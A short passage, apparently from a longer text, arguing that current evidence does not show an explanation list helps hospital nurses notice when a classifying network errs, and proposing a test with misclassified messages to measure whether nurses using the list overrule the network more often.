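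None of this shows that the list helps nurses notice when the network is wrong. If the hospital wants the list to do that, the testers need to show nurses messages that the network has marked incorrectly and check whether nurses with the list overrule the network more often than nurses without it.
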